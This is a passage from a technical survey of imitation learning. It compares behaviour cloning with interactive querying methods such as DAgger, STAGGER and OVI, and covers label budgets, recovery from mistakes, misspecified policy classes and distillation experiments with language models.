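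No study here measures C for people, but *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (Chandok and Park, 2026) gives an idea of how long each action takes during a demonstration. It timed three people marking dots in a stack of images. The median time was 0.5 to 0.6 seconds before moving to another image and 1.3 seconds before placing a marker. If a person needed ten seconds to make sense of an isolated image from somebody else's session, C would be between about 8 and 20. With μ = 10, the threshold is 100, so questions would still have the better guarantee. With μ = 100, the threshold would be 10, and the choice would depend on which actions the learner asked about.

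Correcting a short stretch of states may take an expert less effort than labelling each state separately, since the expert has to work out the situation only once. Li and Zhang leave the effort of such interventions to future work. In earlier experiments, they sampled 50 states from each episode, and they report comparable results.

### What counting episodes hides and what counting labels hides

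STAGGER's advantage disappears if each episode that contains a question counts as one unit. The million questions in the example then count as a million units, the same as a million demonstrations. With that many demonstrations, behaviour cloning's bound is 0.02, a tenth of STAGGER's. Foster and colleagues count episodes in this way, so their lower bound of order H/N for active learners doesn't conflict with Li and Zhang's result.

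Li and Zhang note that the proof of this lower bound also applies to labels. In its environment the learner stays in its starting state, so 1,000 answers from the same episode contain no more information than one. Any active learner therefore needs on the order of H/ε labels to reduce its loss to ε. Since μ = 1 in this environment, STAGGER needs only about log|Π| times as many. Li and Zhang do not determine how many labels a learner needs for other environments and other values of μ.

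Behaviour cloning needs on the order of H/ε demonstrations in this environment, or H²/ε recorded actions. But an offline learner could avoid the extra factor of H by stopping each recording after the first step. STAGGER's saving here therefore comes from avoiding repeated labels rather than from recovering from mistakes.

On other problems, sparse recording isn't enough. Suppose, in the earlier example, behaviour cloning uses one random state from each of a million demonstrations. Its error rate in the expert's states is about 20/1,000,000. Multiplying by RH gives a bound of 20, the same as for 1,000 complete demonstrations. STAGGER's bound is lower by a factor of R/μ because its labels come from states the learner itself reaches.

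Counting labels leaves out the time spent acting in the environment, which Li and Zhang assume to be free. STAGGER plays a whole episode for each answer, so with 1,000-step episodes, a million answers take a billion steps. At ten steps per second, a real car would have to drive nonstop for more than three years, while the expert could provide a million labels by recording 1,000 demonstrations in about 28 hours. STAGGER must also update its policy after every answer, whereas behaviour cloning trains once. It is therefore best suited to tasks where the simulator is fast and the expert's time is expensive.

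### Asking only when unsure

Most of STAGGER's questions are unnecessary in hindsight. In the example, the learner makes at most 20 mistakes in expectation over a million queried states, so nearly all the answers confirm what it would have done anyway. A learner that could identify the states where it is uncertain might need far fewer answers.

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies such a learner for an expert that gives noisy answers. The learner fits a model of the expert's action probabilities and asks the expert only if its remaining uncertainty could change which action looks best. The guarantee assumes that the true probabilities belong to a known class of models and that the learner has an online regression algorithm with low regret. The number of questions also depends on the noise and on how much an answer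 in one state reveals about other states.

If an expert picks the better of two actions with probability 0.9, the majority of three answers is right 97% of the time. If the probability is 0.51, the learner needs about 10,000 answers for similar confidence. The margin is the difference between the expert's probabilities for the two best actions. Sekhari and colleagues' bounds include a term for how often the noise-free policy visits states with a small margin. Small-margin states that only the learner or the noisy expert would reach don't add to this term.

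The other quantity is the eluder dimension, roughly the length of the longest sequence of states in which the earlier answers still leave the expert's next choice open. It is small for linear models with few features, but it can be very large for other classes. Suppose the list contains the expert's policy and 1,000 others, each of which differs from the expert's in one state of its own. Asking in one of these states eliminates only one policy, so the learner may have to ask 1,000 questions, although log|Π| is only 6.9. STAGGER's bound avoids the eluder dimension because STAGGER doesn't decide when to ask.

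### Demonstrations first, then a few questions

Many developers already have some demonstrations when they start querying the expert. WARM-STAGGER uses them to discard every policy that disagrees with the expert on any recorded action, then runs STAGGER on the rest. If the demonstrations reduce 485 million policies to 1,000, log|Π| falls from 20 to 6.9, and STAGGER needs about a third as many queries for the same guarantee.

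Li and Zhang prove that WARM-STAGGER's loss is at most a constant times the smaller of two bounds. One is STAGGER's bound with the shortened list. The other is behaviour cloning's bound with a longer list, which contains every way of combining the candidates' rules at different steps. The proof requires the longer list because STAGGER draws a new policy at every step, so a single episode can contain the mistakes of many policies. If each step has its own rule, the original list already includes all these combinations. If the steps share parameters, the logarithm of the list's length can be up to H times as large. With 1,000 demonstrations, the bound of 20 in the earlier example could then rise to 20,000, which is more than the whole reward. Li and Zhang conjecture that the original list is sufficient.

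They also construct a problem on which the combination does far better than either source of data alone. An expert drives along the edge of a cliff. Their conditions allow, for example, episodes of 1,000 steps, with 200 states on the edge, 32,000 on a safe slope beside it, and 10,000 actions. The expert moves at random among the edge states and visits a random slope state about eight times per episode. A wrong action on the edge sends the car over the cliff permanently, while a wrong action on the slope sends it to a rest area with a single exit. The expert never visits the rest area. Each step on the edge or the slope earns a reward of 1, as does taking the exit. In a state without a label, the learner picks an action at random.

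| Learner | Data | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Fewer than 200 demonstrations | Loses at least 500 with probability at least 1/2 |
| STAGGER | Up to 16,666 questions | Loses at least 500 with probability at least 1/2 |
| WARM-STAGGER | 2 demonstrations and 3 questions | Loses nothing with probability above 1/2 |

The training data for behaviour cloning never includes the exit from the rest area, so the learner has to learn the right action in most of the 32,000 slope states. STAGGER has a cold-start problem because its early policies drive over the cliff almost immediately, and a randomly chosen step from such an episode is almost always at the bottom. Each query to the expert has at most a 0.2% chance of adding a new edge state to the data.

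WARM-STAGGER's two demonstrations contain 2,000 steps, which almost certainly include every edge state. The learner can then drive safely until it makes a mistake on the slope, which traps it in the rest area for most of the episode. A randomly chosen step is therefore likely to be in the rest area, where a single answer from the expert shows the learner how to leave.

In this problem μ is 999, because a mistake on the edge at the first step loses every later reward. Three questions are enough here, although the μ-based bound would suggest that questions are of little use when μ is this large. The demonstrations already teach the learner to avoid the serious mistakes, and the questions deal with mistakes that lose no reward once the learner knows the exit. As in Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound, the very large number of actions prevents the learner from finding the exit by luck.

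Li and Zhang also simulated a smaller version with 200 edge states, 1,000 slope states, H = 100 and C = 1, in which only the edge states earn reward. Starting with 800 recorded actions, WARM-STAGGER needed far fewer labels than behaviour cloning or STAGGER. With only 200 recorded actions, it still had to explore the edge states first.

### Experiments and their budgets

Li and Zhang compared the methods on four simulated walking and running tasks from the MuJoCo benchmark, with episodes of 1,000 steps. With the same number of labels, STAGGER generally did better than behaviour cloning, and on several tasks it did at least as well with half as many. The gains were smaller on the easier tasks, Ant and Hopper. When each expert answer counted as two recorded actions, WARM-STAGGER with a suitable share of demonstrations did best overall. TRAGGER did worse than STAGGER and often worse than behaviour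 cloning, which fits the argument against labelling whole episodes.

These experiments give each method the same number or total cost of labels, but not the same variety of states. The main comparison of all three methods used 400 labels for the easier tasks and 1,200 for the harder ones. Behaviour cloning received consecutive steps from the expert's episodes, so 400 labels covered less than half of one demonstration, while STAGGER's 400 labels came from 400 different episodes. Li and Zhang justify this by noting that performance on these tasks depends little on episode length, and they found similar trends with 2,000 and 4,000 labels. But an offline learner trained on random states from many expert episodes would have been a better control. The tasks also have continuous actions, so the theorems don't apply.

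Boyalakuntla, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter*, provide a better-controlled comparison. A robot arm has to push objects aside until it can grasp a target, while the arm itself blocks the camera's view. The teacher is a trained network that sees the position of every object in a simulator, and the student sees only what the camera would show. Boyalakuntla and colleagues tested the student on 511 new scenes:

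| Training data | Labels | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's episodes only | 26,373 | 66.7% |
| Student's episodes, labelled by the teacher | 26,373 | 87.8% |
| Teacher's episodes only | 111,555 | 78.8% |
| Teacher's episodes, then one round of DAgger | 57,125 | 87.1% |
| Teacher's episodes, then three rounds of DAgger | 111,555 | 90.7% |

Every student received the same number of training updates. The comparison at 26,373 labels may favour the student's episodes, because the student that played them also learned from labels, and Boyalakuntla and colleagues don't say whether the total includes those. The result after one round of DAgger avoids this problem, since its 57,125 labels include the original demonstrations, and it is 8.3 percentage points better than behaviour cloning trained on almost twice as many labels. On this task, asking about the student's states would be worthwhile even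 if an answer took somewhat more effort to get than a recorded action. The teacher is a program, so C is probably close to 1.

The budgets are harder to compare in Li and colleagues' experiments with software-repair agents. On SWE-bench Verified, their DAgger-style students scored 27.3% and 29.8%, which was 4.4 and 6.4 percentage points higher than behaviour cloning. On-policy distillation scored 23.4% and 26.2%. For behaviour cloning, the teacher attempted 2,338 training tasks, and the student learned only from the 684 attempts that passed the tests. DAgger-style training ran 2,560 episodes and used all those that ended in a valid submission. The two methods ran similar numbers of episodes, but DAgger may have trained on more than three times as many.

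Li and colleagues did match the number of training samples in a separate study with the smaller student. At the largest budget, DAgger-style training solved 26 of 100 tasks and behaviour cloning solved 19. If the two results are independent, the difference is only slightly larger than its standard error. The teacher also chose at least 60% of the actions on average throughout training, so the states never came from the student acting alone.

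Chandok and Park trained a model to use annotation software by imitating a simulated annotator. After behaviour cloning, the model never completed two of their nine tasks, which involved tracking animals and their limbs. They then collected 50 new episodes per task, in which the model chose 90% of the actions and a program that knew the correct annotation chose the rest. After further training on these data, the model attempted 30 new examples of each task but never placed a marker or clicked the button that ends a task.

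Chandok and Park conclude that the model fails because the tasks are too difficult for it, not because errors compound. This is plausible, but 30 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to about 10%. They also didn't train a model on the same number of additional demonstration labels, so the experiment doesn't compare the value of answers and demonstrations. A cold start may also have contributed, because a model that never places a marker seldom reaches the later stages of the task, where it would need other answers.

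### What the experiments leave out

None of these four studies measures μ, so none of them tests the condition C < R/μ. Good results from querying don't show that μ is small. In the clutter task, for example, pushing an object out of the workspace counts as a failure. If success earns 1 and failure 0, R is 1, and μ is the largest amount by which a single wrong push can lower the teacher's chance of success. If one push can turn a nearly certain success into a failure, μ is also close to 1, and the bound gives no reason to pay more for an answer than for a recorded action. Yet the answers were much more useful than extra demonstrations. Chandok and Park's failure doesn't show that μ is large either, because a model that can't learn the task will fail even if single mistakes do little harm.

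With a simulator, researchers could directly estimate how much the student's mistakes hurt performance. They could return to a state the student has reached, force the student's wrong action, let the teacher finish the episode, and compare the result with episodes in which the teacher acts from that state onwards. Averaging over the student's mistakes would give the average gap in the performance difference lemma. Estimating μ would be harder, because a random sample can easily miss the worst mistake. Without either number, a developer who pays five times as much for an answer as for a recorded action can't use these results to predict whether asking will be worthwhile on a new task.

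## Learners that cannot represent the expert's policy

Most of the guarantees so far assume realizability, meaning that the learner's policy class contains the expert's policy. In practice it often doesn't, which statisticians call misspecification. A small language model can't reproduce everything a large one does, and a car with cheap sensors can't copy an expert that has better ones. Under misspecification, more demonstrations can't reduce the error rate to zero, and the gap between active and offline learners can return even when all steps share the same parameters.

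Suppose the road has a one-step exit from the ditch, so μ = 1, and H = 100. The learner's network is so small that it can represent only two policies. The "careful" policy picks a wrong action on the road with probability 0.001 per step and never takes the exit. The "resilient" policy picks a wrong action on the road with probability 0.002 per step and always takes the exit. The demonstrations show only the road, so with enough of them behaviour cloning picks the careful policy, which loses about 4.8 per episode. An active learner also gets the expert's answers in the ditch, where the careful policy is always wrong, so it picks the resilient policy and loses about 0.2 per episode.

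### The loss that remains with unlimited data

Let e be the lowest error rate in the expert's states that any policy on the list achieves. For behaviour cloning that counts wrong actions, Foster and colleagues give a bound on the loss of order

R·H·( log(|Π|/δ)/N + e ),

and they note that it is tight in general. The first term disappears as N grows, but R·H·e remains. With R = H = 100 and e = 0.001, it is 10 out of a possible 100.

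DAgger's guarantee leaves a remainder of μ·H·e′, where e′ is the error rate of the best single policy in the states that the learner visited during training. Because μ replaces R, quick recovery matters again. But e′ can be much larger than e. For example, a small network may fit the expert's driving on the road but lack the capacity to also fit it in the ditch, so the remainder can be large even when μ is small.

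Foster and colleagues also show that log-loss behaviour cloning avoids the explicit factor of H under a stronger measure of misfit, the chi-squared divergence between the expert's and the policy's distributions over trajectories. For a deterministic expert, this divergence χ² is the average of 1/q over the expert's episodes, minus 1, where q is the probability that the policy gives to all the expert's actions in an episode. If the best policy on the list has divergence χ², the loss is at most of order R·(log(|Π|/δ)/N + χ²).

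A policy that gives the expert's action a probability of 0.999 at each of 100 steps has q ≈ 0.905 and χ² ≈ 0.105. With R = 100, the remainder R·χ² is about 10.5, slightly more than R·H·e = 10. For a deterministic expert, χ² is never smaller than H·e for the same policy, because multiplying the per-step factors 1/qₜ gives at least as large an excess over 1 as adding up the errors. The factor of H is therefore still present, but inside χ². The improvement is in the sampling term, as in the realizable case. If every policy on the list sometimes gives an expert action a probability of zero, χ² is infinite and the guarantee provides no finite bound.

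### The barrier for next-token prediction

A better offline method might avoid the remaining factor of H. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied how far this is possible in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*. They measure misfit by the squared Hellinger distance between trajectory distributions. They want a learner whose distance from the expert is at most C times that of the closest policy on the list, plus a sampling error that vanishes with more data, and they call C the approximation factor.

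Next-token prediction, in their broad sense, is any training that adds up a separate loss for each step, as behaviour cloning does. Minimising such a sum can select the worse policy. Suppose the list for a road with a permanent ditch contains two policies. The first is wrong at all 100 steps of any episode that starts in fog, which happens once in 1,000 episodes. The second is wrong only at the first step, but in 99 of 1,000 episodes. Over 1,000 of the expert's episodes, the first makes 100 wrong choices and the second makes 99, so with enough data a learner that minimises total mistakes picks the second. But the second loses about 9.8 per episode, and the first only about 0.1. Log loss ranks the policies the same way if both put a probability of 0.99999 on their preferred action, because every wrong choice then adds the same 11.5.

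Rohatgi and colleagues prove that the approximation factor of log-loss training grows in proportion to H, even for policies with well-behaved probabilities, and can be infinite when some probabilities are close to zero. Two changes help, though the factor of H remains. Mixing a little of the expert's own probability into the policy's during training removes the dependence on tiny probabilities. Training several policies on separate parts of the data and then choosing among them makes a bad outcome less likely.

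The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this problem. An older statistical method, the ρ-estimator, achieves a constant C from the same data. It compares candidate policies in pairs, using the ratio of the probabilities they give to each complete trajectory, and limits how much any single trajectory can count. It then picks the policy whose worst comparison is the least bad. In the fog example, comparing whole trajectories shows that one policy fails in 99 times as many episodes as the other. But the method requires a min-max search over policies, with a product of H ratios inside it, which makes it impractical for neural networks.

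Two further results suggest that no simple fix exists. The first concerns learners that choose a policy from the list one step at a time, given the expert's exact rules up to that step and their own earlier choices. Rohatgi and colleagues construct a list without parameter sharing on which every such learner has a factor of order H. This covers Forward training, so some forms of querying don't help either. However, the misfit in the construction is only 2⁻ᴴ, or about 10⁻³⁰ for H = 100, and a hundred times that is still negligible. The growth of the factor for ordinary log-loss training doesn't depend on the misfit being so small.

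The other result concerns computing time for simple sequence models that choose each token from a weighted sum of fixed features. It relies on a standard cryptographic assumption that a computer can't quickly find a hidden parity rule (whether a secret selection of bits contains an odd number of ones) when some of the example answers are wrong. Under this assumption, no efficient offline algorithm can make C grow much more slowly than a power of H, though a factor such as √H remains possible. For models with only two tokens, Rohatgi and colleagues give an algorithm that learns the sequence in chunks of K steps and achieves a factor of order H/K. It runs in polynomial time for any fixed K, but its running time grows steeply with K.

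The hardness result doesn't cover learners that receive the expert's probabilities, which a developer distilling one language model into another often has. Rohatgi and colleagues also leave open whether interactive learners that don't work step by step can improve on the factor of H. μ appears in none of their bounds. Closeness between trajectory distributions limits the learner's loss under every reward function, including those for which a single mistake forfeits all the reward.

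### A first move that is hard to learn and easy to correct

Matching the expert's reward can be much easier than reproducing its behaviour. Foster and colleagues' two-step example, which illustrates this, is like a driver choosing an exit from a roundabout with 1,000 exits. The expert picks at random among a secret set of 500, which lead to a main road where any second action earns 1. The other exits lead to a side road with a fork, where only one of the two turns earns 1. The expert knows the right turn but never drives on the side road.

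An active learner that picks exits at random reaches the side road in half of its episodes, and it needs only one answer from the expert there to learn the turn. After ten episodes, the probability that it has that answer is more than 99.9%. Once it knows the turn, it loses nothing whichever exit it takes, so it doesn't need to learn which exits the expert prefers. Foster and colleagues show that a version of DAgger does this.

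The list here includes the expert's policy, but it is large. It contains every set of 500 exits combined with either turn, so log|Π| is about 690. An offline learner never finds out the turn, so it has to learn the exits instead. Foster and colleagues prove that this takes a number of demonstrations proportional to the number of exits if the learner is proper, meaning that it must output a policy from the list. An improper learner may output any policy. In this example a proper learner has to choose uniformly among 500 exits, and at least 375 of them must be the expert's for it to lose no more than 1/8. That takes about 550 demonstrations.

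An improper offline learner needs only one demonstration, because it can take the exit shown there every time and always reach the main road. The restriction to proper learners therefore accounts for the whole gap in this example. Foster and colleagues expect that a more complicated construction would extend the result to improper learners, but they don't give one. The restriction doesn't affect the active learner, since it can combine any 500 exits with the right turn.

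A companion example makes the second move hard as well. The side road now has 1,000 actions. Half of them earn 1, but the learner doesn't know which, and the expert would pick at random among that half. AggreVaTe's value feedback, in the form that Foster and colleagues assume, gives the learner the reward that each of the 1,000 actions would lose, so a single visit to the side road is enough. Each answer gives DAgger only one of the 500 good actions, so if it has to be proper, it needs a number of episodes proportional to the number of actions. Value feedback doesn't help a proper offline learner, because the expert never visits the side road, and at the roundabout all exits have the same value if the expert takes over afterwards.

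This result proves a gain from value feedback, whereas earlier guarantees showed only that algorithms such as AggreVaTe are no worse than DAgger. The example has the same weakness as the first, because an improper learner could repeat the one action that the expert named. The feedback is also more informative than in AggreVaTe's original procedure, which measures the cost of only one action per episode. Foster and colleagues only sketch the proof of the lower bound for DAgger.

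In both examples μ = R = 1, because a wrong second action loses the whole reward, although a wrong exit loses nothing if the expert acts from then on. The bounds based on μ depend only on the worst mistake, so they predict no benefit from querying.

### When the student can't use the teacher's answers

With a misspecified list, the two kinds of learner can differ even when there is only one step. *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) treats a language model's complete answer as a single action, so H = 1 and errors can't compound.

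Suppose a teacher solves a type of problem with a shortcut in 99% of its answers and with a longer method in the other 1%. The student is too weak to use the shortcut but can carry out the longer method. An offline student then needs about 100 demonstrations to see one it can use. Let C be the largest ratio between the probability that the best student gives to an answer and the probability that the teacher gives to it. C is 100 in this example, and it is 1 when the student can represent the teacher. Zhang and colleagues prove that on some problems every offline learner loses at least on the order of min{1, C·log|Π|/N}, even if the teacher and the best student are both always right.

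An active student can write out a long method itself and query the teacher for the probability of that method. The student then no longer depends on how often the teacher demonstrates the method, but it must sometimes produce the method itself. In Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for active learners, C compares the best student with the student's starting model instead of with the teacher. The guarantee does not involve μ, because there is no later step at which to recover from a mistake.

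Their experiments with language models agree with part of this account. They improved a base model by reinforcement learning, then trained the same base model to imitate the result, so the student could represent the teacher. On number puzzles and mathematics problems, behaviour cloning matched the teacher, and on-policy distillation was neither more accurate nor faster. Behaviour cloning fell well short of the teacher when the student probably couldn't represent it, as with the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp.

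But this comparison didn't include on-policy distillation from the teachers that the student couldn't represent, so it doesn't show that querying them would have closed the gap. The two kinds of teacher also differ in other ways. A teacher trained from the student's own base model probably writes in a style similar to the student's, which may make it easier to imitate regardless of what the student can represent.

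### Learning what actions are worth

A student can perform nearly as well as its teacher while behaving quite differently. Zhang and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-0528 with an 8-billion-parameter student on AIME mathematics competition problems. Their performance differed by only 5.5 points, but their distributions of answer lengths alone differed by 30 percentage points in total variation (the largest difference between the probabilities the two models assign to any set of lengths). A learner that optimizes reward could ignore such differences.

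Viano and colleagues build on this idea with On-Policy Value-Based Imitation Learning (OVI), an algorithm that assumes only that a list 𝒬 of candidate functions contains the expert's Q-function. This can be a much weaker requirement than being able to represent the expert's policy. Suppose a driver chooses between two equally good lanes by some complicated rule involving the number plates of nearby cars. A policy that copies the driver has to represent the rule, while the Q-function only has to give the two lanes equal value.

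The performance difference lemma gives the learner's loss as a sum over steps of the expert's advantage under Qᴱ, in the states that the learner visits. Qᴱ is unknown, but it belongs to 𝒬. If the expert's actions don't have a much higher value than the learner's under any function in 𝒬, they don't under Qᴱ either, and the loss is small. The task then becomes a game in which one player picks the function in 𝒬 that maximizes the estimated loss, and the other adjusts the policy to reduce it. The goal is a saddle point, where neither player can gain much by changing its choice.

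To keep the data at each step fixed while it adjusts the policy there, OVI trains one step at a time, like Forward training:

1. Play the finished policies up to step t − 1 in a batch of episodes, and ask for the expert's action in each state reached at step t.
2. Start with equal probabilities for all actions.
3. Find the function Q in 𝒬 that gives the expert's answers the largest total advantage over the current policy.
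4. Multiply the probability of each action a in state s by e^(ηQ(s, a)), where η is a small step size, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times, average the resulting policies, and move on to step t + 1.

The answers to the expert queries serve for all the rounds at that step. Viano and colleagues prove that the loss is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after a number of queries of order

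H⁵R⁴·log|A|·log(|𝒬|/δ) / ε⁴,

up to further logarithms. The size of the policy class doesn't appear, and neither does μ. The fourth power of 1/ε makes the bound very large, since halving ε multiplies it by 16. With H = 10, R = 1, ten actions, ε = 0.1 and log(|𝒬|/δ) = 20, it is about 46 billion before constants. A variant called OVI+ plays fresh episodes between rounds and needs on the order of H³R²·log(|𝒬|/δ)/ε² queries, or two million in the example, but the number of episodes still grows with 1/ε⁴. If 𝒬 is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members, the original algorithm also needs only on the order of 1/ε² queries.

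Offline learners can't make the same use of a small list 𝒬. Consider a two-step episode in which the expert always turns left and then earns 1. Turning right would also earn 1 if the expert acted afterwards, but it leads to a state that never appears in the demonstrations, where only one of two actions earns 1. The list contains two Q-functions, which differ only in which action that is. Both give left and right the same value at the first step, so a learner that derives its policy from them has no basis for choosing left. It turns right half the time, picks the wrong action in half of those cases, and loses 1/4 on average, however many demonstrations it has. Viano and colleagues prove a loss of at least 1/4 for a broad class of offline learners that turn value functions into policies.

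Behaviour cloning would avoid the problem here by always turning left. But if there were many starting states with an unrelated choice in each, it would have to learn every choice separately. Viano and colleagues prove that on problems with X states, every offline learner can need on the order of X/ε demonstrations, even though 𝒬 contains only two functions and H = 2. On these problems, a single answer from outside the expert's usual states is enough for OVI. The proof assumes nothing about the form of the offline learner's policy, so it also applies to improper learners, unlike Foster and colleagues' two-step result.

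Knowing the reward function instead of Qᴱ isn't enough, even for a learner that can query the expert. Viano and colleagues give another two-step family in which every interactive learner needs on the order of X/ε rounds despite knowing the full reward function. The reward function identifies which states are good but not which actions lead to them, whereas Qᴱ captures both.

### Experiments with shrinking networks

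Viano and colleagues tested OVI on four simulated control tasks. The expert was a network with two hidden layers of 64 units, and the learners had two layers of 2 to 64 units. Offline methods received ten expert trajectories, and interactive methods received ten rounds of expert answers along their own trajectories. Each result is an average over 50 runs.

Behaviour cloning and DAgger did well with 64 units but worse as the networks shrank. OVI did best at every size and still performed well with only two units per layer. SPOIL, an offline method that also learns value functions, generally deteriorated faster than OVI. This supports the claim that querying and value functions work best together, because OVI uses both, while DAgger uses only querying and SPOIL only value functions.

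In a separate artificial problem, OVI's loss of reward fell much faster than DAgger's, but its trajectory distribution never got closer to the expert's because it had learned to earn the same reward in another way.

These experiments used a simplified OVI with one policy for all steps, so they don't test the algorithm in the theorem. Network width also only roughly indicates what a learner can represent, and small networks may be harder to train for other reasons. Viano and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on language models.

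### Limits of asking

Querying also has difficulties when no policy on the list fits the expert. Li and Zhang proved in *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* that a proper online learner, which must play a policy from the list in every episode, can't always achieve sublinear regret, so its average regret may never approach zero.

A task with a fork at the first of its 100 steps shows why. The expert turns left, and each road then has one correct action. The learner has two policies, "Left" and "Right", named for the way they turn at the fork. Each always takes the wrong action on the road it chooses, but would take the correct one on the other road. Whichever policy the learner plays, it disagrees with the expert on at least 99% of the steps. Over all K episodes, the two policies' average error rates in the visited states add up to 1, so the better one in hindsight has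 an error rate of at most 0.5. The regret is therefore at least 0.49·K. Choosing a policy at random before each episode doesn't help, because the visited states depend on the policy the learner actually plays.

Li and Zhang fix the problem by letting the learner play mixed policies, which redraw a policy from the list at every step according to a set of weights. The states then depend on the weights rather than on a single draw, and the learner's error rate in any fixed set of states is a weighted average of the policies' error rates. Standard no-regret algorithms can handle this. In the example, a weight of about 0.505 on "Left" brings the regret to zero.

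Mixing removes the regret, but the mixed policy still disagrees with the expert half the time, because regret only compares the learner with the policies on its list, which are all poor. A small μ reduces the harm from each remaining error, but neither mixing nor a small μ adds better policies to the list.

Finding good weights efficiently is a separate problem when the list is long. Li and Zhang's first algorithms use ordinary supervised learning as a subroutine but need extra conditions on the policy class. Their later *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning* (agnostic means the expert need not be on the list) allows any policy class but assumes that the learner can sample from a distribution that covers the relevant states well.

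A good expert can also be a poor teacher for a particular student. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, each action is a point in a plane and earns 1 if its vertical coordinate is at least 0. The expert's points scatter around (−2, 2) and earn 0.977 on average. A student whose points must be centred on the vertical axis imitates the expert best from (0, 2), and also earns 0.977. A student whose points must be centred on the line where both coordinates are equal imitates the expert best from (0, 0), where it earns only 0.5, although it could earn almost 1 further up that line.

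Zhang and colleagues' guarantee for active learners therefore requires the expert's probabilities to favour higher reward among the policies that the student can represent. They split the expert's signal into α times the reward and a remainder that reflects the expert's other preferences. Suppose a student comes within ε of the best score on the expert's signal, and the remainder adds at most d more to its score than to the best student's. Its reward is then at most (ε + d)/α below the best student's. For example, a strong preference for short answers does no harm if none of the good students can write short answers.

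In one test, they distilled two 7-billion-parameter teachers into the same student, which initially averaged 25.0% on AIME problems. On-policy distillation from Skywork-OR1-Math-7B raised the score to 32.8%, while distillation from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B raised it only to 27.1%. The estimated bound on the student's loss was also smaller with the Skywork teacher. But the estimate uses the rewards of policies saved during training, so a developer couldn't have used it to choose a teacher beforehand.
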